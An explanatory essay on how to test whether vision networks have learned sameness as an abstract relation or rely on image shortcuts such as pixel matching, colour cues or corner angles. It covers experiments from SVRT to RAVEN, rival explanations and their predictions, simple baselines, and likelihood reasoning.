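# Testing whether a vision network has learned sameness as an abstract relation or relies on image shortcuts

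## The same-different task and what abstract sameness means

In the same-different task, a person, animal or machine receives two objects and reports whether they are the same or different. Psychologists use it to study relational thinking because the right answer depends on how the objects compare, not on what either one is like. Living subjects find it easy. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which three-month-old infants and honeybees learned to tell pairs of the same object from pairs of different ones, and others in which infants under a year old needed fewer than ten examples. Artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal values called weights until their outputs fit a set of labelled examples, have been much slower to learn the task. When a network does answer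 correctly, it is often unclear how.

Tests of whether vision networks recognize sameness usually put both objects in a single image. For example, an image might show two irregular closed loops, drawn in black outline on a white square, one at the upper left and one at the lower right. In a "same" image the loops are identical, and in a "different" image their shapes differ. The answer can't be determined from one loop alone, because any loop in a "same" image could also appear in a "different" image next to a loop of another shape. Matthew Ricci, who ran some of the best-known experiments on the problem, told Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* that sameness is the simplest question about an image that "has nothing to do with its features". In ordinary image classification, a network can learn to respond to features that pictures in a category share, such as the fur, ears and muzzles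 of dogs, but "same" images need not have any visible feature in common.

### Sameness as a function of two items

Sameness can be written as a function *S* that takes two items and returns "same" if they are equivalent and "different" otherwise. Equivalence has its usual mathematical meaning: every item is equivalent to itself; if *x* is equivalent to *y*, then *y* is equivalent to *x*; and if *x* is equivalent to *y* and *y* to *z*, then *x* is equivalent to *z*. Some procedures that resemble sameness fail the last condition. Suppose a network answers "same" whenever two items overlap in at least 95% of their pixels. A series of small changes can then turn one shape into a quite different one, even though the network labels each consecutive pair "same". This network would make no mistakes on a test where every pair is either identical or very different, but it would not be computing *S*.

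The function must also give the right answer for any two items, and this is what makes the relation abstract. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the ability that interests psychologists as extending beyond the objects a subject has already met. A lookup table with the correct answer for every pair of a thousand shapes matches *S* on those pairs but has no answer for any pair that includes a new shape. In practice, an object can be too small or too faint for the network to register, so a tester has to state the range of items over which a claim of abstract sameness is meant to hold.

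Nothing so far settles which items are equivalent. The tester has to choose. Take a photograph of a mug, cut out along its edge, and pair it with four other items. The label of each pair depends on the choice:

| Second item | Identical pixels, wherever placed | Identical up to position, size and rotation | Same physical object | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the cut-out | same | same | same | same |
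| Copy, enlarged and turned on its side | different | same | same | same |
| The same mug, photographed under another lamp | different | different | same | same |
| A mug of another design | different | different | different | same |

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 picture puzzles. The set includes several versions of sameness. In problem 1, two shapes count as the same if one is a copy of the other moved to a new place. Problem 19 also allows a change of size, and problem 21 allows a change of size and a rotation. A loop and a half-size copy lying on its side are therefore different under problem 1 and the same under problem 21. In all three problems, the tester fixes a set of permitted transformations, and two shapes count as the same if one of those transformations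 turns one into the other.

Problem 20 resembles these three cases but does not quite fit the recipe. Its rule is that one shape must be the mirror image of the other, reflected across the line midway between them. "Is the mirror image of" is not an equivalence relation, because a lopsided shape is not its own mirror image and the mirror image of a mirror image is the original. It becomes one only if the tester also accepts plain copies. So a network could judge equality perfectly and still fail problem 20.

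A short list of pixel transformations cannot define sameness for photographs and three-dimensional objects. In most of their experiments, Tartaglini and colleagues define "same" as having identical pixels, but they note that two pictures of one species of parrot could reasonably count as the same in another version of the task. In one further test, they use computer-rendered scenes of objects on a table, where the two "same" objects are the same 3D model under different rotation and lighting, so their pixels never match. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) goes further and holds that sameness in this field should mean that objects share a visual concept, not that they are similar pixel to pixel.

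The choice of definition affects how to interpret both successes and failures. If a network trained on exact copies labels a rotated copy "different", it may have learned a narrower equivalence than the tester intended, which is a smaller fault than having learned no relation. Under the pixel definition, a network can classify every clean image correctly by pixel matching, which means laying one image region over another and judging sameness by how well they coincide. A high score on such images therefore doesn't show whether the network matches pixels or compares objects.

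### The networks and their training

Most of the experiments concern two kinds of network. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns and pool them over neighbouring positions, so that an object produces a similar response wherever it lies. Researchers often use a deep variety called ResNet. Because each filter covers only a small area, only units in late layers can respond to two objects that are far apart in the image.

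A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then use an operation called attention to update each patch's numbers with information from every other patch, weighted by how relevant the network computes that other patch to be. Two distant objects can therefore interact in the first layer. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason transformers did better than convolutional networks in their tests, although the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

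Training from scratch means starting from random weights and showing the network only images for the task of interest. In pretraining, researchers first train the network on a large general collection. In this literature, that is usually ImageNet, a set of photographs with category labels, or the 400 million captioned images used for CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with their captions. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the task itself, typically with a new final layer that outputs one of the two answers. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,400 same-different images, far fewer than the networks had seen in pretraining. Pretrained networks are harder to interpret because some of what they do on the task may come from the earlier images or, as Tartaglini and colleagues suggest, from captions with phrases such as "same" or "two of".

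A test with equal numbers of "same" and "different" images has a chance level of 50%, because a network that guesses or always outputs "same" will be right half the time. If 70% of the images were "same", always answering "same" would score 70%, so a reported accuracy means little unless the balance of the test set is also reported. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Gupta, Rane and colleagues trained small convolutional networks from scratch on ten versions of the task. In most cases, accuracy on new images of the same ten kinds settled almost exactly at the 50% chance level.

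### How the problem arose

Fleuret and colleagues designed the SVRT problems to compare people and machines on puzzles that depend on how parts are arranged. Each problem has two categories of black-and-white images, 128 pixels on a side, and a rule that separates them. A program generates the shapes at random, so memorizing individual shapes doesn't help. Twenty participants classified images one at a time, with feedback, and passed a problem once they had made seven correct choices in a row. Nineteen passed problem 1, after about three images on average. Seven failed problem 21, which involves changes of size and rotation.

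The machines used methods that predate the dominance of deep networks. The better of the two methods, boosting, adds up the votes of many simple rules, each of which checks one numerical property of the image. After 10,000 training examples, its error on problem 21 was still 50%. On problem 1, its error depended on which properties the rules could check. The error was 43% with counts of black pixels in rectangular areas, 13% with edge statistics added, and under 2% when measures of the image's spatial frequencies (its Fourier and wavelet coefficients) were also added.

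The method behind that last figure had no means of finding the two objects, let alone comparing them. Fleuret and colleagues say that the frequency features exposed symmetries in the images. For exact copies, this could happen for a simple reason. If a shape has Fourier transform *F*(*k*) and its copy is displaced by *d*, the power of the whole image at frequency *k* is 2|*F*(*k*)|²(1 + cos(*k*·*d*)). The cosine term puts regular dark bands into the spectrum whatever the shape is, and two unrelated shapes do not produce them. The researchers also found cruder cues. In problem 8, where one category has a small shape inside a large one, a threshold on how widely the black pixels spread misclassified only 9% of images, even though the designers had tried to remove gross differences between the categories.

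Seven years later, when convolutional networks could already sort photographs into a thousand categories, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) tested them on the same puzzles in *Not-So-CLEVR*. They trained nine networks of different depths and filter sizes on each of the 23 problems, with a million training images per problem. Even the best network for each problem did worse on sameness problems than on problems about spatial relations such as "inside" or "touching", and it stayed close to chance on some of the sameness problems.

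But the 23 problems also differ in their images, which could have caused the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second test that used the same images for two tasks. Each image held small squares of random black and white pixels on a blank background. One task was to judge whether any two squares were identical, and the other was to judge whether the squares lay side by side or one above the other. The researchers could vary the size and number of the squares and the size of the image. They reasoned that a network that learned the rule should do so about equally well under all these settings, whereas a network that stored examples should struggle as the number of possible images grew.

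On the spatial task the networks learned at once under every setting. On the same-different task learning deteriorated as the image grew from 30 to 180 pixels on a side. Above 60 pixels, more than half of the ten training runs never left chance, and the runs that did learn reached lower accuracy. More squares in the image also lowered accuracy. Larger squares made no difference, although going from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels raises the number of possible squares from 512 to more than 500 trillion. (Quanta Magazine's account has larger shapes hurting the networks, which is not what this experiment found.)

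Changing the square size did not hurt performance, although a network that memorized particular squares should have failed there first. Kim and colleagues propose that their networks learned "subtraction templates", filters with a positive and a negative region that cancel when the same pattern falls on both. Each template works for any pattern but only for one relative placement of the two objects, so a larger image requires more templates. When the researchers put each square in a separate image and fed the images through two copies of one convolutional network, the difficulty almost disappeared. This suggests that the networks had more trouble separating the objects than comparing them.

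The experiment measured how easily networks learn the task, using their accuracy on a continuous stream of newly generated training images. It did not test whether networks that learned the task had learned the rule, and a network can be slow to learn a rule. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) observe in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that others nevertheless cited this work for the broader claim that feed-forward networks, in which signals run only from input to output, cannot learn same-different relations. Later work using deeper networks, pretraining or other training methods has produced high scores on several versions of the task.

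High accuracy on training images does not show that a network has learned abstract sameness, as another experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates. They trained a relation network, which compares all pairs of image locations, to judge sameness for coloured shapes. Six colours and two shapes gave twelve possible objects, and they left one out of training. Accuracy rose to around 90% on the training images but stayed at chance on images with the missing object, say a cyan square, even though the network had trained on cyan circles and on squares of other colours. With only eleven objects in training, the network could reach 90% without learning a rule that applied to the twelfth.

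A network that labels its training images correctly could have learned either sameness or a shortcut that gives the same labels on those images, such as matching pixels, comparing colours or remembering particular shapes. Testing it on new images of the same sort usually doesn't make the two easier to tell apart. A tester therefore has to work out what evidence would show that correct answers come from the relation.

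## Rival explanations of a correct answer and what each predicts

The first step is to list the ways a network could answer correctly and work out how each would lead it to answer on images unlike those in training. If two explanations predict the same answer on every image in a test, the test can't distinguish them, however many images it contains. A tester who writes the list before making any images can choose images on which the predictions differ.

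### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly sorted new pictures that followed this pattern, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects elsewhere, because it had learned to use their location instead of their shape.

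At least three rules fit the training pictures in this example. One uses shape, one uses location, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also fit new pictures of the same sort, but pictures with randomly varied sizes would rule out the counting rule. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets by the images they work on. Many rules fit the training images, including rules that merely store them. Fewer also work on new images of the same sort, and this smaller set includes the shortcuts. The intended rule works on images of a different sort as well. The researchers note that a convolutional network could not have used location in this way because of how it is built, so the plausible explanations depend on the network as well as on the images.

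*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robot controllers that follow instructions in words, defines a shortcut statistically. The instruction specifies the task *T*, but the training images also contain an irrelevant cue *Z*. In training, task A tends to come with cue A and task B with cue B, so the mutual information between *T* and *Z*, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is above zero. The test swaps the cues, and the shortcut rate is the percentage of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that usually came with the cue in training.

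The same-different task has only two answers, so every error on a crossed image, where the cue points to the wrong answer, matches the cue even if the network was guessing. The tester therefore also needs accuracy on uncrossed images, where the cue points to the right answer. A network that follows the cue gets every crossed image wrong and every uncrossed image right, while a network that guesses gets about half of each wrong.

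### Ways to be right

A network may answer correctly because it has memorized the training shapes. With 1,200 training shapes, the number Tartaglini and colleagues used, there are 719,400 pairs of different shapes but only 1,200 pairs of identical ones, so the network could learn a detector for each identical pair and answer "different" to everything else. It would make no mistakes on the training shapes, but it would answer "different" to every pair of new shapes and score 50% on a balanced test.

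Psychologists have long considered this explanation for animals. In a matching-to-sample task, a pigeon sees a sample picture and must choose the one of two other pictures that matches it. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* recounts B. F. Skinner's proposal that the bird learns a chain of responses to particular pictures and not the relation between them. Experiments described in *Avian Visual Cognition* separated several versions of this idea using three cartoons: a duck, an apple and some grapes. Three samples, each with two possible wrong choices and two sides for the right choice, make twelve displays, and the pigeons trained on six of them. A bird that remembered whole displays should fail on the other six. A bird with a rule for each picture, such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck", should pass those six but fail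 on new pictures. A bird with a concept of matching should pass both.

What the pigeons learned depended on how many times they had to peck the sample before choosing. Those that pecked it once or not at all seemed to learn each display as a whole. Those that pecked it twenty times did as well with new pictures as with the training pictures. None of the birds gave substantial evidence of learning a separate rule for each picture. Both groups saw the same cartoons but solved the task differently, so a tester can't tell from the task how it was solved.

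Pixel matching is another candidate. Kim and colleagues' subtraction templates are one form of it, in which each filter works for only one relative placement of the two objects. Two 4×4 squares can sit in about 1,400 relative placements without overlapping in a 30-pixel image, and in about 62,000 in a 180-pixel image. This growth is consistent with the networks' difficulty with larger images. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018), an earlier report of the same experiment, describes the networks as solving the task by rote memorization, but under the template account they memorize relative placements rather than the squares themselves. The template account does not explain why accuracy fell as the number of squares grew, because one matching pair is enough to make an image "same" and a single template should still detect it. A different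 kind of pixel matcher would work at any placement, including those that never occurred in training.

If training objects that differ in shape also differ in colour, texture, size or some other property, a network can judge sameness correctly on them by comparing that property alone. Tartaglini and colleagues consider a related possibility, that the network checks whether small patches of pixels, or even single pixels, have the same values in both objects without comparing the objects as wholes. Such a network could confuse two objects made of the same patches in a different arrangement.

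A network may instead compare whole objects, but reliably only for familiar kinds of object. It could turn each object into a list of numbers that describes its shape, colour and texture, and answer "same" when the two lists are similar enough. Tartaglini and colleagues think their best transformer does something like this. It learned how similar two line drawings must be to count as the same, then answered "same" to nearly every image in several families whose "different" objects resembled each other more than the line drawings had. A similarity threshold also has the same flaw as the 95% pixel rule.

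Animal experiments have found similar limits. Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*, trained birds to report whether all the notes in a sequence were the same. The birds transferred this skill to new notes within the training range of pitches, but showed limited transfer outside it. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* raises the concern that pigeons trained to match red and green may then match blue and yellow because the new colours resemble the old ones. Successful transfer from shapes to colours would be more convincing evidence of a rule.

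The familiar range can be very small. In *A case for restricted-domain relational learning* (2009), monkeys and pigeons learned a same-different task with eight pictures. They did well on new pairings of these pictures, which rules out memory for trained pairs, but did not transfer the task to new pictures. They had learned something relational that applied only to those eight pictures.

The remaining explanation is that the network computes the function *S* from the previous section for any two items at all. This is hard to tell from comparison within a familiar range by looking at answers alone, because a network that passes on every kind of object tested may still fail on others. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for such a limit inside a pretrained vision transformer by replacing its internal descriptions of the objects' colours or shapes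 with invented ones. The network usually judged sameness correctly when the invented descriptions were sums of familiar ones, did somewhat less well with blends of familiar ones, and failed with random numbers. The researchers call this a limited form of abstraction. It went beyond memory for particular objects but did not extend to arbitrary items.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts for six tests. In the tests on new positions, new shapes and new families, "same" means an exact copy, and "different" objects differ in colour wherever the family has colour. Altered copies are rotated or resized versions that the tester counts as the same. In the cue-conflict test, two objects share a colour but not a shape, and the right answer is "different". In the test on comparing relations, the task is to decide whether two pairs show the same relation,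 as in relational match-to-sample. "Fail" means accuracy well below the training level, often no better than chance.

| The network… | New positions | New shapes | New families | Altered copies | Cue conflict | Comparing relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remembers trained shapes or pairs | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| matches pixels at trained placements | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail without a second step |
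| matches pixels at any placement | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail without a second step |
| compares colour only | pass | pass | fail if the family has no colour | pass | fail | fail without a second step |
| compares whole objects within a familiar range | pass | pass | fail if the family is too unfamiliar | pass if the change is familiar | pass | fail without a second step |
| computes sameness for any items | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

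Passing a test counts only against the explanations that predict failure. Passing on new shapes, for example, counts only against memory for trained shapes. A network with such a memory still passes the cue-conflict test, but only because it answers "different" to every pair it hasn't stored. No single column separates the last row, abstract sameness, from all the others, so arguing for it requires several kinds of test.

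Failing on altered copies is only weak evidence of pixel matching, because a network that has learned exact identity as a general rule also fails on them. Passing is strong evidence against pixel matching. In the last column, the "second step" is a comparison of two answers. A network that matches pixels within each pair, gets "same" for one and "different" for the other, and then checks whether the two answers agree will solve the task without any broader notion of sameness between objects. This test therefore measures whether a network can compare the relations themselves, however it judged each pair.

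Explanations that predict the same score can predict different errors. On a balanced set of new shapes, a network that remembers its training pairs scores 50% by always answering "different". A strict pixel matcher does the same on altered copies. A similarity threshold that is too loose for a new family of images also gives 50%, but by always answering "same". A network that cannot see the objects properly might make both kinds of error. Testers should therefore report the proportion of "same" answers for each kind of image as well as overall accuracy.

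Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on images that differ clearly from the training images, have a well-defined right answer, and are hard for most current models. Difficulty suits a benchmark meant to drive improvement, but it matters less for choosing between explanations, because a test that every network passes can still be useful if one explanation predicts failure.

### Pixel matching on a 3 by 3 grid

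A small example makes the pixel-matching predictions concrete. Take a V shape that fills the left column and bottom row of a 3 by 3 grid, which is five dark cells. Beside it are its copy after a quarter turn and a different shape, made of the left column plus the bottom-middle and centre cells:

```
V shape     quarter turn     different shape
 # . .         # # #             # . .
 # . .         # . .             # # .
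 # # #         # . .             # # .
```

The pixel matcher slides one shape over another and records the largest number of dark cells that overlap. It answers "same" if this number reaches a threshold.

| Pair | Largest overlap | Answer if rotated copies count as the same |
|---|---|---|
| V shape and exact copy | 5 | same |
| V shape and different shape | 4 | different |
| V shape and quarter-turn copy | 3 | same |

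With a threshold of 5, the matcher rejects the rotated copy. At 4, it accepts the different shape but still rejects the rotated copy, and at 3 it accepts everything. No threshold accepts the rotated copy and rejects the different shape, because the different shape overlaps the V in more cells than the rotated copy does.

A matcher could also count at each of the four quarter turns and keep the highest count. The rotated copy would then reach 5, the different shape would stay at 4, and a threshold of 5 would work again. A test with rotated copies therefore excludes only matchers that don't check rotations. The same limit applies to changes of size, reflection and every other alteration. It therefore helps to include alterations that a simple search over positions and angles can't undo, such as a change of lighting on a three-dimensional object.

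If "same" always means an exact copy, a network can answer correctly by checking that all cells coincide. This strict pixel matching doesn't depend on any particular shape, so it works for handwritten letters, coloured shapes and photographs, and it passes every held-out family, however different the new family looks from the training images. Success on a new family can be good evidence that a network isn't relying on memorised shapes, but it cannot rule out strict pixel matching. A looser matcher, such as one that accepts 95% overlap, could fail on a family whose members differ only in small details, but it would fail because of its threshold, not because the objects are unfamiliar.

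### How far one score can separate explanations

Suppose that a network labels 93 of 100 test images correctly. Two explanations of its behaviour predict accuracies of 95% and 90%. If each image is an independent trial, the probability of 93 correct answers at accuracy *p* is proportional to *p*⁹³(1 − *p*)⁷. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

(0.95 / 0.90)⁹³ × (0.05 / 0.10)⁷ ≈ 1.2.

This is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the result should change the odds between the explanations. A tester who thought them equally likely beforehand should now favour the explanation that predicted 95% by only about 54 to 46. If the rival had predicted 50%, the ratio would be (0.95 / 0.50)⁹³ × (0.05 / 0.50)⁷, which is more than 10¹⁸. The network's score is the same in both cases, so the evidence is stronger in the second only because the predictions are further apart.

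A larger test helps when the predictions are precise. If the network's true accuracy is 95%, about 275 images are enough on average to favour 95% over 90% by a factor of 100. A test needs far fewer images when the predictions are further apart. Ten images on which the explanations predict 95% and 50% provide, on average, about as much evidence as 300 on which they predict 95% and 90%.

Real explanations are seldom so precise, though. Pixel matching and comparison of whole objects both allow for some noise, so neither implies 95% accuracy rather than 92%. If both predict only high accuracy on exact copies, testing a million images of exact copies would measure accuracy precisely but favour neither explanation. The images may also not be independent trials. The test sets of Tartaglini and colleagues each contain 6,400 images, but only 100 objects appear in them. If the network misperceives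 one object, it may get many images wrong, so the result carries less information than the number of images suggests.

Tartaglini and colleagues consider four hypothetical networks: one compares only colour, one only texture, one only shape, and one requires all three to match. On the ordinary test set of coloured shapes, "same" objects match in all three properties and "different" objects in none, so all four networks score 100% and the likelihood ratio between any two of them is exactly 1. The researchers then made images for all eight combinations of matching and differing properties. On the six combinations missing from the ordinary test set, the four networks do not all give the same answer. When only colour matches, for example, the colour comparer answers "same" and the other three answer "different". A transformer that the researchers trained from scratch on coloured shapes came close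 to the colour comparer's pattern.

When two explanations fit a result equally well, the choice between them depends on what the tester already believed. Geirhos and colleagues suggest a default, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for interpreting animal behaviour, that testers shouldn't credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut could adequately explain its performance. This is a sensible limit on what a tester should claim, but it isn't evidence that the network used the shortcut. The rule also doesn't specify which explanations count as low-level. Matching pixels at any placement is simple to program, but it may be hard to learn for a convolutional network that needs a separate filter for each placement. Geirhos and colleagues hold that what is easy for a network to learn depends on its architecture, training data, objective and learning procedure.

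The same caution applies to training methods that raise scores. Gupta and colleagues switched their small convolutional networks to meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights so that it can learn each of many related tasks from a few examples. The deepest network then labelled new images of the ten training kinds almost perfectly. Because it might have memorized shallow properties of those kinds of image instead of learning the relation, the researchers also tested it on kinds left out of training.

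### Baselines to run before the network

A baseline is a simple procedure that can't have the ability in question. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running one to find out whether a test requires that ability, and they mention a system that answered questions about a film without access to the film. If a baseline scores well, a network's high score shows little about whether the network has the ability.

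Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network to detect whether an image contained a closed outline among scattered line fragments, and it reached 99.95%. As a baseline, they trained a version that could examine only small squares of the image, 33 pixels wide. It still scored close to 90%, so the first network's accuracy does not show that it traced the outline. They found the cue by analyzing which squares affected the restricted network's answers. Every distracting fragment had lines longer than 33 pixels, so a short line with a loose end meant that the main outline was open.

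However, the original network did not depend heavily on the same cue. It still did well when the researchers changed the distracting fragments in a way that made the restricted network fail. The restricted baseline therefore showed that the images allowed a local solution, but not that the more powerful network used it. To find out which solution a network uses, a tester can compare its scores with the baseline's on several altered test sets, or compare the two networks' answers image by image.

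For the same-different task, three baselines cover many of the simpler explanations.

The pixel matcher cuts out both objects, slides one over the other and finds the position with the fewest mismatched pixels. The tester sets the mismatch threshold on the training images and then keeps it fixed. Counting mismatches works better than counting overlap, because a small shape can fit entirely inside a large one. The matcher should reach 100% on exact copies in every family, and a test it solves perfectly can't show whether a network has learned sameness or is only matching pixels. The tester can also let the matcher rotate and resize the objects, and record which of these options makes each altered test solvable.

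The colour-histogram comparer counts how many pixels of each colour an object contains and answers "same" if the counts are close. It ignores where the pixels are, so rotation doesn't affect it. On the 3 by 3 grid, the V, its rotated copy and the different shape all have five dark cells, so the comparer answers "same" when the V is paired with either of the others. It is right about the rotated copy and wrong about the different shape, the reverse of the strict pixel matcher's results. Both baselines therefore fail a test that includes both sorts of pair. If the histogram comparer scores well on coloured objects, this suggests that the "different" pairs differ too obviously in colour.

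The third baseline is a classifier that sees only one of the two objects, with the other painted out. One object carries no information about the relation, so the classifier should score 50%. If it doesn't, the image generator has introduced a bias. Suppose that "same" images use all 100 shapes equally often, while "different" images use only 50 of them. A classifier that answers "different" for those 50 shapes and "same" for the rest is right on every "different" image and half of the "same" images, or 75% overall. Tartaglini and colleagues avoided this kind of bias by showing every pair of objects equally often.

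The one-object classifier can't detect cues that depend on both objects together, such as the total amount of black in the image. Testing for these cues requires a classifier that uses summary statistics of the whole image, and the frequency features that Fleuret and colleagues used with boosting are suitable. Those features worked on exact copies, which is a reason to run such a baseline even when the generator appears balanced.

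### Pixel matching as a shortcut or a narrow relation

Whether pixel matching is a shortcut depends on what the tester means by "same". If "same" means having identical pixels regardless of position, a strict pixel matcher computes that relation. Its judgments form an equivalence relation, and it answers correctly for objects it has never seen. *When Listening Becomes Easier* defines a shortcut cue as one that a tester can vary independently of the right answer. That is impossible here, because a pair counts as "same" exactly when its pixels match, so pixel matching would not be a shortcut by that definition.

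If "same" means the same physical object or the same category, a tester can build "same" pairs whose pixels differ, such as a mug photographed under two lamps, but not "different" pairs whose pixels are identical. On this definition, a network that only matches pixels is using a shortcut, and only the "same" images expose it. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* argues for a definition of this kind. The argument is strong for photographs, where exact copies hardly ever occur. It is weaker for experiments that ask whether a network can represent any equivalence at all, because identity is the simplest one, and a network that computes it over arbitrary objects has done something that a memorizing network cannot.

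Some forms of pixel matching count as shortcuts even on the narrow definition. Templates tied to the placements seen in training fail when the objects move to new ones, although position shouldn't matter. A matcher that accepts 95% overlap doesn't compute an equivalence relation. A strict matcher that works at any placement has neither fault. A network that behaves like one has learned sameness of pixels, which is a more accurate description than saying that it learned sameness or that it only found a shortcut.

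## High scores obtained without the relation

Networks, pigeons and language models have all scored well on tests of a relation by relying on other cues, and in several cases researchers have identified the cue. These cues arise when a choice made in designing the images, such as how large the shapes are, how the wrong options differ from the right one, or which digit stands for which colour, happens to line up with the answer. Testing on a different kind of image can reveal a problem, but to identify the cue, researchers had to suspect a particular one and make images on which it no longer gave the right answer.

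### A dot inside a contour

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks could learn enclosure, alongside a same-different task. Each image, 227 pixels on a side, held one closed wavy outline, 22 open fragments of similar outlines and a red dot. The network had to report whether the dot lay inside the closed outline. The researchers had already tried to remove shortcuts. They added the fragments so that simple correlates of enclosure would not reveal the answer, and they kept outside dots at least 23 pixels from the image border because inside dots rarely fell closer to it.

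The researchers used AlexNet, an early convolutional network with few layers, and the much deeper ResNet-50, both already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained the networks further on 2,000 enclosure images, setting aside a tenth for validation. AlexNet scored 51% on the validation images when only its last layer could change, and 74% when all its layers could. ResNet-50, with all layers free to change, scored 99.8%.

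The researchers then made three new sets of 60 images. In one, they drew the outlines through 16 control points instead of 10, which changes how the curves look. In another, they replaced the wavy outlines with squares and pieces of squares. In the last, they enlarged the closed outline until it spanned 80% of the image, up from between a sixth and a third in training.

| Images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
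|---|---|---|
| Validation images, as in training | 74% | 99.8% |
| Outlines from 16 control points | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares | 65% | 59.7% |
| Much larger closed outline | 57% | 60.0% |

Six students learned the task from 150 images with feedback, and their accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the new sets, so the new images were not inherently hard.

Baker and colleagues chose the large outlines to test whether the networks judged how close the dot was to a contour. A dot inside the outline was never more than about 38 pixels from it in the training images but could be up to about 90 pixels away in the enlarged outlines, so a network that used closeness should start calling inside dots "outside". Accuracy fell, and AlexNet did worse on this set than on the other two.

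This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 60 images, each score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so AlexNet's 57% is not reliably lower than its 63% or 65%. ResNet-50 did just as badly on squares, which the researchers had kept close in size to the training shapes. The closeness account also predicts middling scores in training, because an outside dot can be near one of the image's many fragments. That fits AlexNet's 74%, but ResNet-50 could not have reached 99.8% this way.

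As a more direct check, the researchers moved the dot to every possible position in two images and recorded AlexNet's answer each time. It answered "inside" for nearly every position within the closed outline. When the outline stood alone, it also answered "inside" for most positions outside it, including three of the image's four corners. When fragments surrounded the outline, the wrong answers formed patches that did not follow the nearby contours, and Baker and colleagues found little sign that closeness caused them. The three follow-up tests show that neither network had learned a general rule of enclosure. They do not establish that the networks relied on distance, and nobody mapped ResNet-50's answers.

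Baker and colleagues did not retrain the networks on corrected images. A corrected set would vary the size of the closed outline widely and place inside and outside dots at the same distances from it, so that distance would not distinguish them. If ResNet-50 still failed on squares after this training, distance could not be the reason.

### More sides or fewer

The same researchers ran an experiment in which the shortcut is easier to identify. Each image contained two regular polygons with different numbers of sides (three, four or five), and a red dot marked one. The network had to classify whether the marked polygon had more sides. ResNet-50 reached 100% on validation images and AlexNet 99.7%. AlexNet reached 84.4% even when only its last layer was trained.

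The check was to double the number of sides, giving polygons with six, eight and ten sides. Every network's accuracy fell to 50% or 51%. The fully retrained AlexNet answered "more" to every image, and the version with only its last layer retrained did so for all but one.

Baker and colleagues speculate that the networks used the angles at the corners. A dot near a 60° corner marks a triangle, which always has fewer sides than its partner, and a dot near a 108° corner marks a pentagon, which always has more. The network needs to examine the other polygon only when the dot marks a square. If all the pairings are equally common, a network that examines only the marked polygon is right on every triangle and pentagon and on half of the squares, or 83% of the images. AlexNet with its last layer retrained scored very close to that. The angle account also explains the errors on the new polygons.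 Their corners measure 120°, 135° and 144°, all wider than a pentagon's, so a network that had learned to answer "more" for wide corners would give that answer every time.

The arithmetic only makes the account plausible, since Baker and colleagues did not test it separately. But a designer could have found the problem beforehand by running the one-object baseline, because its score of 83% would have shown that the training images hardly required a comparison. Using a wider range of polygons, so that most of them appear as the larger and the smaller equally often, would remove most of the cue.

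### Puzzle sets that give away the answer

In *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021) review their experiments on the SVRT picture puzzles with LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and the larger GoogLeNet. Both networks scored between 50% and 59% on eight of the puzzles that involve comparing shapes. At least one network did far better on three others that also seem to require a comparison. LeNet reached 98% on problem 16, and GoogLeNet reached 86% on problem 6 and 95% on problem 17. The researchers traced these scores to additional information in the images that made comparing the shapes unnecessary. GoogLeNet did not use the cue in problem 16 and scored 50%, which shows that the same cue can raise one network's score without helping another.

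They also suggest that a network can judge pairs throughout the set by a few rough features, because the program draws "different" shapes independently and two such shapes hardly ever look alike. A ResNet-50 that scored above 90% on problem 1 made its mistakes on "different" pairs that shared such features, for example two shapes with three sharp corners each. These errors fit a network that relies on rough features, but a network that compares whole shapes imprecisely could also make them.

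To fix this problem, Stabinger and colleagues rendered scenes of two chessboards whose pawn arrangements were either identical or differed by one, five or ten pawns. GoogLeNet did no better than chance when the camera was rotated to an angle. Without the rotation it did surprisingly well, but only after it was first trained on easier versions.

The flaw in RAVEN was in the answer options. RAVEN is a set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of human intelligence. Each puzzle shows a 3 by 3 grid of panels with the last one missing. The panels in each row follow rules, such as the shape staying the same or the size increasing. The solver picks the missing panel from eight options, so guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. The program made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the right one, so the right option has more in common with the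 other options than any wrong option does.

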